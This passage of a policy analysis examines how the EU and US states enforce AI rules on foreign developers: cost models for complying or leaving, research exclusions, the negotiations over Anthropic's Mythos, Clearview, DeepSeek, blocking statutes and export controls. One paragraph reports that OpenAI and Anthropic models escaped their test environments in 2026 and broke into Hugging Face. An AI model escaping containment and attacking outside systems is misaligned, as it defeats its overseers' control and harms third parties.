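| Telling users that they are talking to a machine | Easily |
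| Filtering out certain requests | Easily |
| Delaying the release | Easily |

The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for the duties that matter most to safety research, such as testing and security. It may do little to spread safeguards that a company can switch off for users in the United States.

### When a developer complies, splits its product or leaves

A developer will put up with EU rules only while the European market is worth more than they cost. Take a hypothetical company with these figures:

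worldwide revenue: $50 billion a year

share of revenue from the EU: 15%

profit margin on EU sales: 40%

The margin leaves out the cost of training, which the company would pay even if it left Europe. Its stake in the European market is then

50 × 0.15 × 0.40 = $3 billion a year

and the maximum fine is

50 × 0.03 = $1.5 billion

Let *A* be the cost the company bears however it complies, such as tests and the European customers it loses because of the rule. *S* is the extra cost of keeping a separate version for Europe, and *W* is the profit it loses in other countries if it applies the rule there too.

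cost of complying only in the EU: A + S

cost of complying worldwide: A + W

cost of leaving: $3 billion

The developer will choose the cheapest option. It leaves if each way of complying costs more than $3 billion. Otherwise, it applies the rule worldwide when *W* is smaller than *S*, and splits its product when *S* is smaller. The costs below are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

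| Rule | A | S | W | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests before release | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Comply worldwide (0.3) |
| A filter that customers elsewhere dislike | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | Comply only in the EU (0.5) |
| A limit on training that requires a weaker model | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | Leave (3.0) |

The EU can't impose a greater burden on a developer than the profit it would lose by leaving the European market. If a rule cost this company more than $3 billion a year, it would do better to leave. Assuming its margin is the same everywhere, its worldwide profit before training costs is $20 billion, and $3 billion is 15 percent of that, the same as Europe's share of its revenue. A government whose market supplies 15 percent of a developer's profit can therefore make it give up at most 15 percent of that profit. This is more than enough to cover safety tests, but a strict limit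 on frontier training could cost a developer far more.

Fines alone would set a lower ceiling on what the company would spend to comply. If the Commission could only fine the company the maximum every year, the company would pay $1.5 billion rather than obey a rule costing $2 billion. If it expected to be caught only one year in three, the average fine would be $0.5 billion a year, and it would disobey even less expensive rules. The Commission's power to take a model off the market raises the ceiling to the full $3 billion.

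A maximum fine exceeds a company's annual European profit only if the EU's share of its revenue, multiplied by its profit margin, is below 3 percent. With a 40 percent margin, the EU's share would have to be under 7.5 percent. Such a company would have good reason to fear the fine, but it would also lose little by leaving the EU market.

Leaving could cost the company less or more than one year's profit. If it is short of chips and could resell half of its European capacity elsewhere at the same margin, it would lose only $1.5 billion. But its rivals would take over its European customers, who might be worth much more in five years if the industry grows fast. Obeying the rule also costs less if every rival has to obey it, because none of them can then gain an advantage by having a stronger model.

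### How the forecast of 2022 has fared

Bradford distinguishes a *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies comply with an EU law worldwide, from a *de jure* one, in which other states copy the law. The first can lead to the second, because companies that have paid to meet the EU's standard may lobby their own governments to impose it on competitors that haven't.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively predicted both kinds of Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act, then still a proposal. They expected worldwide compliance mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. Nobody can check this yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

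Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions were more accurate for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. The proposal had no special duties for these models, but they thought that lawmakers might add some and that developers might build in compliance by default. Lawmakers did add them, and most leading Western developers have accepted the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

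Signing the code doesn't prove that the EU changed what these companies do in other countries. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law. Mondaq observes that when Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, it did what the code suggests for dangerous models. Anthropic said it did this to prevent misuse and give defenders time to prepare, and it might well have done the same without the EU. Companies like these also influenced the code, which was partly modelled on what they were already doing.

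Other countries have copied the EU's rules unevenly. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles them most closely. It has a category of "high-impact" AI much like the EU's high-risk one, and it requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. China has mostly continued to write separate rules for particular services, although Siegmann and Anderljung thought it more likely than the United States to borrow from the EU. They were right that the US federal government would not regulate more strictly than the EU, and it has instead pressed the EU to go easier on American companies. The new American rules for frontier developers have come from individual US states.

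### American states as gatekeepers

Bradford built her theory on an older idea, the "California effect". California's market is so large that manufacturers often found it easiest to meet its strict environmental standards throughout the United States. California is now trying something similar with frontier AI, although most of the companies concerned are also headquartered there.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some activity that involves no customers.

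The statute doesn't specify what connection to California a developer must have. This hardly matters for a company in San Francisco, but to reach one in Abu Dhabi, California would have to rely on the company's business with Californians, because under the US Constitution a state's courts can hear a case against an outsider only if the outsider has enough contact with the state.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is more explicit. It applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a developer with no office there can come under the law by serving New Yorkers. An Illinois bill, SB 315, covers the same subject. To avoid a similar law there, a developer abroad would have to turn away customers in Illinois, which is harder to do accurately than blocking a whole country.

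The states' penalties are much smaller than the EU's. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine for the company with $50 billion in revenue is 1,500 times as large. California's law also doesn't let the state take a model off the market, as the Commission can. Developers probably comply because the duties cost little to meet and a public breach would be embarrassing, but neither reason would be enough if California tried to limit training itself.

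#### Pigs in Iowa and models in Texas

A US state that regulates what happens elsewhere also risks violating the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court considered how far this power limits the states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very cramped pens. Almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and the producers argued that California was really regulating farms in places like Iowa.

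All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it has practical effects beyond the state's borders. The main test is whether the law favours local businesses over outsiders, and the producers didn't claim that this one did. California won, although the justices split over whether the burden on trade might still be too heavy for the benefit.

By the same reasoning, California could make a safety report a condition of selling a model that a company trained in Texas. Like the pork rule, this condition would affect production in another state. The Court distinguished such conditions from laws that directly regulate dealings wholly outside a state by people with no connection to it, so California probably couldn't forbid a training run in Texas by a company that neither sells nor operates in California.

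*Ross* also leaves room for challenges to very burdensome rules. Because the case concerned trade between American states, a developer in Abu Dhabi could still argue that California was interfering with foreign trade, where courts give states less freedom because the country is supposed to have a single policy. Congress could settle the matter by approving such state laws or by replacing them with one federal rule.

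## Where market access stops working

A developer can avoid conditions on sale by using its strongest model only for its own research, or by leaving a market whose rules it dislikes. It can also ignore the rules if it has no staff or property within a court's reach.

### Research and internal use

The AI Act exempts most research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to a company's purely internal use of its own model, as long as that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

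Lawmakers wrote the research exclusions to protect scientific freedom and avoid burdening experiments that might come to nothing, but the exclusions are as useful to a company with 100,000 chips as to a university. A developer in Abu Dhabi could train a very powerful model, use it to write code, design experiments and produce training data, and then sell Europeans only a smaller model that came out of this work. The powerful model may never come under the EU's rules, even though the smaller one has to meet them.

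The Commission has one argument for covering the powerful model too. Its July 2025 guidelines treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product for others. A powerful model that generated most of the training data for a smaller commercial model might pass that test. The developer would answer that the commercial model runs without the powerful one, and that guidelines and recitals can't create duties missing from the Act's articles.

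Lawyers can also disagree about whether Article 55 covers early work on a model that the developer later sells. The article requires the developer to assess risks from a model's development, but Article 2(8) excludes development before release. On a narrow reading, Article 55 covers only work after the first release, such as updates. On a broader reading, the exclusion lapses once the model goes on sale, and the developer must answer for how it handled the earlier risks. The code of practice is closer to the broader reading, since it calls for safety work during training. Neither reading extends Article 55 to a model that never goes on sale.

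The dispute became urgent after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from their test environments in 2026. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts think the Act doesn't apply to such incidents, because they happened during testing before release. A Commission official accepted that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but argued that they apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes the official citing the Hugging Face attack as an example.

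The exception for real-world tests does little to help the Commission, because the Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and breaking into Hugging Face was not the intended purpose of these models. The official's argument is closer to effects jurisdiction. If it succeeds, the EU will have authority over foreign research that has already caused harm in Europe, which is of limited use to a government that wants to prevent the harm.

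### How the EU got access to Mythos

A regulator may see little of a model that isn't on general sale, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic restricted it to Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies such as Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic did not intend to release that version generally, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

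The UK AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos model before its launch, according to a Financial Times report cited in Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that the institute found the model completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70 percent of the time. The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depended on Anthropic's cooperation.

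EU officials began asking for access in April. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without result, while OpenAI had volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen to demand access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing, citing short notice.

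At the end of May, Anthropic offered to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Anthropic and ENISA then had to agree on terms. Mediafax reports that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. A source told Agence Europe that the two sides also needed a framework to keep the access secure.

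On 12 June the US government ordered restrictions on Mythos 5, a newer version, and on Fable 5, a version with more safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic withdrew both for all users, DW reported. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but this did not give ENISA access.

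The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA will not get. The UK institute didn't get it either, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. Different safeguards can produce different test results, so outsiders can't judge how much the tests will reveal. OpenAI gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release.

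The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests a negotiated arrangement rather than a formal demand. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its access doesn't replace an inspection by the AI Office.

The research exclusions were only one possible reason for the wait. The AI Office also could not compel anyone until 2 August, and the American order complicated the talks. But in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS doubts whether the EU had any authority over the model. It thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the exclusion for work before release, and finds the law unclear on a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack systems there.

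Anthropic announced Mythos and let a British government body test it. A developer that wanted to avoid attention could keep a similar model secret, use it for its own research, and sell a weaker one.

### Developers that keep products out of Europe

A developer can also refuse to sell in a territory, or delay selling there. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research group GovAI, measured how often this happens. It covered 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the United States. It also used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

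The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. GovAI counts 68 cases in total, apparently counting a release twice if it was held back in both places. It tentatively attributes 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The remaining three have no clear main cause.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. Of the four companies, Meta held back the largest share of its releases in the EU, about 26 percent.

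These attributions are open to doubt. GovAI had to rely on public sources, and a company whose product isn't ready has an obvious reason to blame EU regulation. The study has not gone through formal peer review, and its headline rate weights minor and major releases equally. The EU waited for the world's leading model only once, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days late, though European developers could use the model from the first day.

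GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The study is therefore better evidence about privacy law than about how developers will respond to safety rules.

Apple's decision in June 2026 to hold back Siri AI in the EU had a precedent. In June 2024 the company said it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, to the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to let rival products work with their own, and said that opening its systems to rivals could endanger users' privacy and security. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that Apple was practically admitting that the features would shut out competitors. Both had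 an interest in how the law was seen, Apple in making it look harmful and Vestager in making it look necessary. European iPhones got Apple Intelligence in spring 2025.

#### Whether a delay shows a strong rule

A company that delays a release over a law evidently expects the authorities to enforce it, so the delays are a sign that the rule is strong. But companies may also delay because regulators are slow or the rule is vague. Arnal, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, notes that Britain and the EU have broadly the same data protection law. The British regulator quickly decided that Meta could train its AI on users' public data, whereas the EU's data protection board took months to issue an opinion. A strict but clear rule might cause fewer delays than a mild one that companies can't interpret.

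The pressure sometimes changes a developer's behavior. After the Irish regulator objected in June 2024, Meta delayed its plan to train on Europeans' public posts by almost a year. When training began, Meta let users object to the use of their data. A privacy regulator can count this outcome as a success.

Withholding a model from a country's market helps the government much less if its concern is what the model can do. A criminal in a third country could use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon even if nobody in Lyon can buy a subscription.

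In early 2026 GovAI found no delays for publicly released models, only for restricted ones such as Mythos. It suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

### Fines that nobody can collect

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied tens of billions of photographs from the internet so that police can identify people by their faces. EU data protection law covers foreign companies that monitor people in the EU, even if they have no customers there. Four countries have fined Clearview under it.

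| Country | Date | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

European fines against Clearview add up to €95.7 million. Clearview called the Dutch decision unenforceable and said it had no place of business or customers in the EU. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said European authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans against the company. Noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest in Europe if prosecutors take up the case.

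Britain's data regulator also fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, but in October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the regulator did have jurisdiction and sent the case back. The regulator may win the case and still be unable to collect the fine.

Clearview has behaved differently where a court could reach it. It settled a US privacy lawsuit by giving the people in its database a stake of about 23 percent in the company, and a federal judge in Illinois approved the settlement in March 2025.

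European authorities had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden's data regulator fined the country's police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service. Fining customers can close a market, but it didn't stop Clearview from collecting Europeans' photographs in the United States. A frontier developer that gave up its European customers could likewise keep training models.

### DeepSeek in Italy

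In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. The two Chinese companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. DeepSeek's app had just disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but many Italians could still open the chatbot in a web browser.

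In June 2025, Italy's competition authority took up a different complaint, that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its answers could be false. This time the company negotiated, and the authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings. The commitments did not settle the privacy case. Still, DeepSeek had changed its product for an Italian regulator despite having no office in Italy, presumably because it wanted Italian users and the changes were easy to make.

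#### Why open weights weaken a sales ban

Neither authority could do anything about copies of the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 under a licence that lets anyone use them, even commercially. The files take up about 690 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a download takes

690 × 8 ÷ 1 = 5,520 seconds, or about an hour and a half

Once users have downloaded R1, they no longer need DeepSeek to run it. Microsoft and other cloud companies soon offered the model from their own data centres. This largely answered the privacy complaint, because users' data no longer had to go to China. If Italy had objected to the model's abilities instead, these copies would have made its order ineffective.

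A licence can deny rights to people in a territory without keeping the model's files out. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, gives individuals and companies based in the EU no rights to the models that process images, but anyone there who ignores the licence can get a copy from somebody else. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a European firm that builds such a model into its own product takes on the duties of the model's provider, so the authorities could at least pursue that firm.

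A ban would therefore still affect banks, hospitals and software companies, which are easy to identify and are already audited. Hardware also limits who can run the full R1, because its weights don't fit in the memory of a server with eight H100s. But smaller and compressed versions need much less memory, and a criminal group would ignore the ban. The developer would also lose little, because it earns nothing from the free copies that Europeans download.

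### Ways to strengthen the hold

Most frontier developers would find it harder to leave a market than Clearview. They have spent enormous sums on training and need customers almost everywhere to recover them. A multinational bank would rather not buy one AI service for New York and another for Frankfurt, and investors would question giving up 15 percent of revenue. GovAI's finding that delays have become rarer is consistent with this pressure, although clearer guidance on privacy law may also explain it. Commercial pressure has no effect on a laboratory that a government funds and that sells nothing.

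A state can also act through firms that the developer needs and that do have local assets. The United States did this with online poker. Many poker companies served Americans from places such as Gibraltar and the Isle of Man, where US prosecutors could not easily reach them. In 2006 Congress prohibited payments for unlawful internet gambling. PartyGaming, then one of the largest operators, stopped taking American players almost at once. PokerStars carried on until 2011, when prosecutors seized its web address and accused its founder and others of disguising gambling payments to deceive banks. The company settled the next year for $731 million.

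A European law could similarly forbid banks, app stores and cloud companies from serving a developer that breaks the rules, but lawmakers would have to add this ban to the AI Act. Payment controls took five years to work against PokerStars. For AI, they could stop subscriptions but not free downloads or research.

#### Making access depend on research

To reach the research itself, a government could bar a company from selling *any* model if the company trains or uses another one in a prohibited way. The EU has done something similar with cosmetics. Since 2013 it has banned the sale of cosmetics that companies tested on animals to meet its rules, even if the tests took place abroad. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban also covered tests done to satisfy other countries' laws, if the company used the results to prove that the product was safe for sale in the EU.

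That reasoning connects the foreign research to the product on sale. A law on frontier AI would have to cover a model that Europeans never use, which would weaken the EU's claim to jurisdiction. The law could keep some connection by covering only research models that helped produce a commercial model, for instance by writing its code or generating its training data. But then the developer would have a reason to hide how it made the commercial model.

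Drug regulation shows how a state can get inspectors into a foreign building. The US Food and Drug Administration can't force its way into a factory in India, but under a 2012 law it can treat a medicine as unfit for sale if the factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection. A manufacturer that keeps the inspectors out then loses its American customers.

An AI law of this kind would need at least the following to verify compliance.

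1. It would have to cover internal models expressly, and every company under common control with the seller. Otherwise the developer could put its research in a sister company.
2. The developer would have to declare all its large data centres, owned or rented, and account for the computing power they used.
3. Inspectors would need access to the sites, the training logs and the internal models. A refusal should count as a breach, as it does for medicines.
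4. Employees would need a safe way to report an undeclared model, and perhaps a reward.
5. The regulator would need enough experts to check all this. The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web.

Accounting for computing power would have to be quite precise. A developer with 100,000 H100s that run all year at 40 percent of their peak speed can perform

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 operations

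A hidden training run of 10^26 operations would use about 8 percent of that, which a careful auditor might notice. A run of 10^25 operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, would use less than 1 percent, which a developer could easily pass off as failed experiments.

Training records also wouldn't show what a finished model does inside the company. ECO reported that Virkkunen told journalists AI companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Inspectors would therefore need records of how the company uses its models too, and the company may not have kept any.

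Even if a developer in Abu Dhabi were willing to admit European inspectors to keep its customers, the Emirati government could refuse the inspectors entry. The EU would then have to decide whether to ban the developer's products because of a decision the developer didn't make.

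## Retaliation by other states and joint enforcement

Besides refusing entry to European inspectors, a host government could forbid companies to obey the EU's rules, or retaliate until the EU gave way.

### Laws that forbid compliance

A blocking statute forbids people and companies in a state to comply with specified foreign laws. The EU adopted one in 1996, after the US Congress passed sanctions that penalised foreign companies for some kinds of business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute bars European companies from complying with the listed American laws and European courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on them. Companies can sue to recover losses those laws cause them. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if disobeying the American laws would seriously harm it.

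The statute faced its hardest test in 2018, when President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions. The EU added those sanctions to the statute's list in August. That month the French oil company Total gave up its share of a huge Iranian gas field, and many other European companies wound down their Iranian business. EU imports from Iran fell from about €10 billion in 2017 to less than €1 billion in 2019. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its shareholders closed it in 2023.

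European companies had more to lose in the United States than in Iran. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States when its German subsidiary ended its contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German court could require the subsidiary to prove that American sanctions weren't the reason, and could annul the terminations. But the German court had to consider whether annulment would cause the company disproportionate losses, so firms with large American businesses might still be allowed to end such contracts.

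Abu Dhabi could pass a similar law forbidding data centres from handing training logs to foreign officials. A developer that still needed Nvidia's chips would probably find a way to comply with Washington anyway, but one that wanted to keep its logs private could use the law as an excuse not to share them.

China has had its own blocking rules since January 2021. They let the Ministry of Commerce prohibit compliance with foreign measures that unjustifiably restrict Chinese companies' dealings with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 lets officials freeze assets and refuse visas, and it allows Chinese companies to sue firms that carry out foreign sanctions against them.

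The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada counts more than 20 Chinese laws and regulations from the past decade that protect broadly defined security interests, many of which explicitly apply abroad. The latest are a revised Foreign Trade Law, in force since March 2026, and the outward investment rules that followed the Manus case. The foundation quotes Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who sees China's selective use of these laws as calculated. China can also back these laws by limiting access to things foreign companies badly need, including its customers and minerals.

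### Rare earths and the 50 percent rule

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electric motors and chipmaking machines. It put seven of them under export control in April 2025. On 9 October 2025 it announced much wider controls that used the American method.

The new rules covered certain foreign-made goods, such as magnets, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. A Japanese magnet worth $1,000 would have needed Beijing's permission to go to Germany if it contained $1 worth of Chinese material. The usual American rule for foreign products with US content would apply to a $1,000 product only if that content were worth more than $250. The Chinese controls also covered magnets made abroad with Chinese technology, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers chips made with American technology. Beijing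 said it would decide case by case on sales for advanced chipmaking and for AI research with potential military uses.

China borrowed from other American rules too. Its citizens needed permission to help foreign rare-earth mines and magnet factories, a restriction much like the US-person rule. China also extended its ban on sales to blacklisted companies to cover subsidiaries in which those companies held at least 50 percent.

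The United States had adopted almost the same ownership test ten days earlier. BIS's affiliates rule extends the restrictions on certain blacklisted parties to foreign companies that are at least half owned by those parties. The National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains that BIS adds their stakes together, so two blacklisted companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent would bring a third company under the rule. Control without ownership isn't enough, and the rule doesn't cover companies in the United States.

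The Netherlands was soon drawn into the dispute between the two governments. The affiliates rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, because its Chinese owner was on the US Entity List. At the end of September, the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, citing serious failings in how it was run. China then stopped the company from exporting chips finished at its Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

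Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls but kept its April controls in force. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes the two suspensions as an exchange.

#### When the year ended

Both governments kept their measures suspended in November 2026 without repealing them. China announced a two-month extension on 9 November, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and BIS extended its own suspension to match.

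| Measure | Suspension was due to end | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| China's rare-earth controls of October 2025 | November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| US affiliates rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

The affiliates rule will return by itself after 10 January unless BIS acts again, as Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) points out.

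China imposed the ban on gallium and the other materials in December 2024 in retaliation for American chip controls. It produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the suspension also covers stricter checks on graphite shipments. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that general licensing requirements and a separate ban on exports to American military users remain in place (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026).

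China extended this last suspension only eight days after BIS released its rule on remote access to chips. The Chinese commerce ministry had called the rule a violation of the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing held back because it sees Trump as its best hope of stopping further export controls, and reimposing the rare-earth controls would have destroyed the truce.

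China therefore got one American rule suspended but did not prevent a new one. Its threat to cut off supplies is also most useful if it isn't carried out, because doing so would give every buyer a reason to pay for mines elsewhere.

### American pressure on EU digital rules

The United States has used trade to push back against the EU's market-access conditions. In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. In November the US commerce secretary suggested that Europe could get lower steel tariffs if it softened its digital rules.

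Canada gave way to similar pressure in June 2025, when it dropped a tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU, by contrast, fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, and X €120 million in December under its law on online platforms. The United States responded later that month by barring entry to Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law.

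The effect of American pressure on the AI Act is less clear. In November 2025, at the height of that pressure, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. But dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a pause, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. The duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers, took effect on schedule. If American pressure had been decisive, those duties would have been the obvious ones to delay.

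Pressure can still influence a regulator without changing the law. The Commission decides which companies to investigate and how much to fine them, and outsiders rarely learn why it did not pursue a case.

### Why heavy use weakens a lever

Companies and states rely on foreign suppliers as long as doing so costs less than the alternative. Suppose a chip buyer would lose $20 billion if the United States cut it off, and could switch to other suppliers for $2 billion. If the buyer expects a 5 percent chance of a cut-off, its expected loss is $1 billion, and it stays. If Washington's behaviour raises that chance to 15 percent, the expected loss is $3 billion, and the buyer should switch.

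Satellite makers did something like this after 1999, when the United States began to treat commercial satellites as munitions. The European manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space offered satellites as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American manufacturers lost market share, though how much of the loss the rule caused is disputed. Congress relaxed the policy in 2013. Thales Alenia stopped offering the satellites that same year, after some of the parts turned out to be subject to American controls.

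Japan began looking for other suppliers of rare earths after China restricted shipments in 2010. It invested in the Australian miner Lynas, and China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the following decade. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the American miner MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price.

China has gone furthest with chips. It backs Huawei's processors and reportedly told chipmakers in 2025 to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Foreign controls very likely contributed to these efforts, although Beijing wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

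All these substitutes took years and remained incomplete, so a government can use a lever heavily for some time before the lever becomes much less effective. But a government that uses it for tariffs and trade disputes may have less leverage when it wants to stop a dangerous training run.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

Joint action makes it harder to find another supplier. The best-documented case in AI is the agreement between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan on machines that make advanced chips.

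| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands lets ASML's licence to ship its most advanced machines to China lapse |
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts American tools and calls on its allies to follow |
| 27 January 2023 | The three governments reach an agreement, which they do not publish |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan starts requiring licences for 23 types of equipment |
| 1 September 2023 | The Netherlands does the same for ASML's newer "immersion" machines, one step below the most advanced |
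| October 2023 | The United States claims control over sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese plants |
| 7 September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over the licensing of those two models |

Chinese companies stocked up on chipmaking machines during the eleven months between the American rule and the first Dutch controls under the agreement. China accounted for 14 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2022 and 46 percent in the third quarter of 2023. ASML said it was also filling older orders, which it could do because other customers had postponed theirs.

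The three governments also controlled different things. The American rules restricted sales to particular factories and stopped US persons from helping them, while the Dutch and Japanese rules mostly covered listed machines. Chinese chipmakers could therefore still buy many less advanced tools, spare parts and repairs. A US House committee found in October 2025 that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Most of those sales appear to have been legal.

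Even so, the strictest controls have held. No Chinese company is known to have bought one of ASML's most advanced machines, and China's attempt to build one is reportedly still at the prototype stage.

The negotiators had unusual advantages. They needed the cooperation of only three governments and a few companies, and the United States could threaten to act alone because ASML's machines contain American parts. A limit on AI training, by contrast, would have to bind every country with enough electricity and chips for a large data centre.

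### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a new body, the International AI Organization, to bring in more countries. It would certify states' regulation of AI, and members would restrict trade with states that failed certification.

1. Governments agree on minimum standards. One sketch would have each state license training runs above 10^24 operations, the firms that carry out large runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
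2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. This way a developer's secrets stay with its national regulator.
3. The organisation checks whether the state has adequate laws and can really enforce them. It then certifies the state or refuses to.
4. Members refuse to import products if an uncertified state's AI went into making them.
5. Members also refuse to export AI inputs, such as chips, to uncertified states.

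*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic version, in which members choose whether to restrict trade, from a strong one, in which a state can't be certified until its own law requires the restrictions. Governments would usually rather leave the cost of enforcing international rules to others. In the strong version, the restrictions apply automatically, so governments would have to organise themselves to avoid enforcing them.

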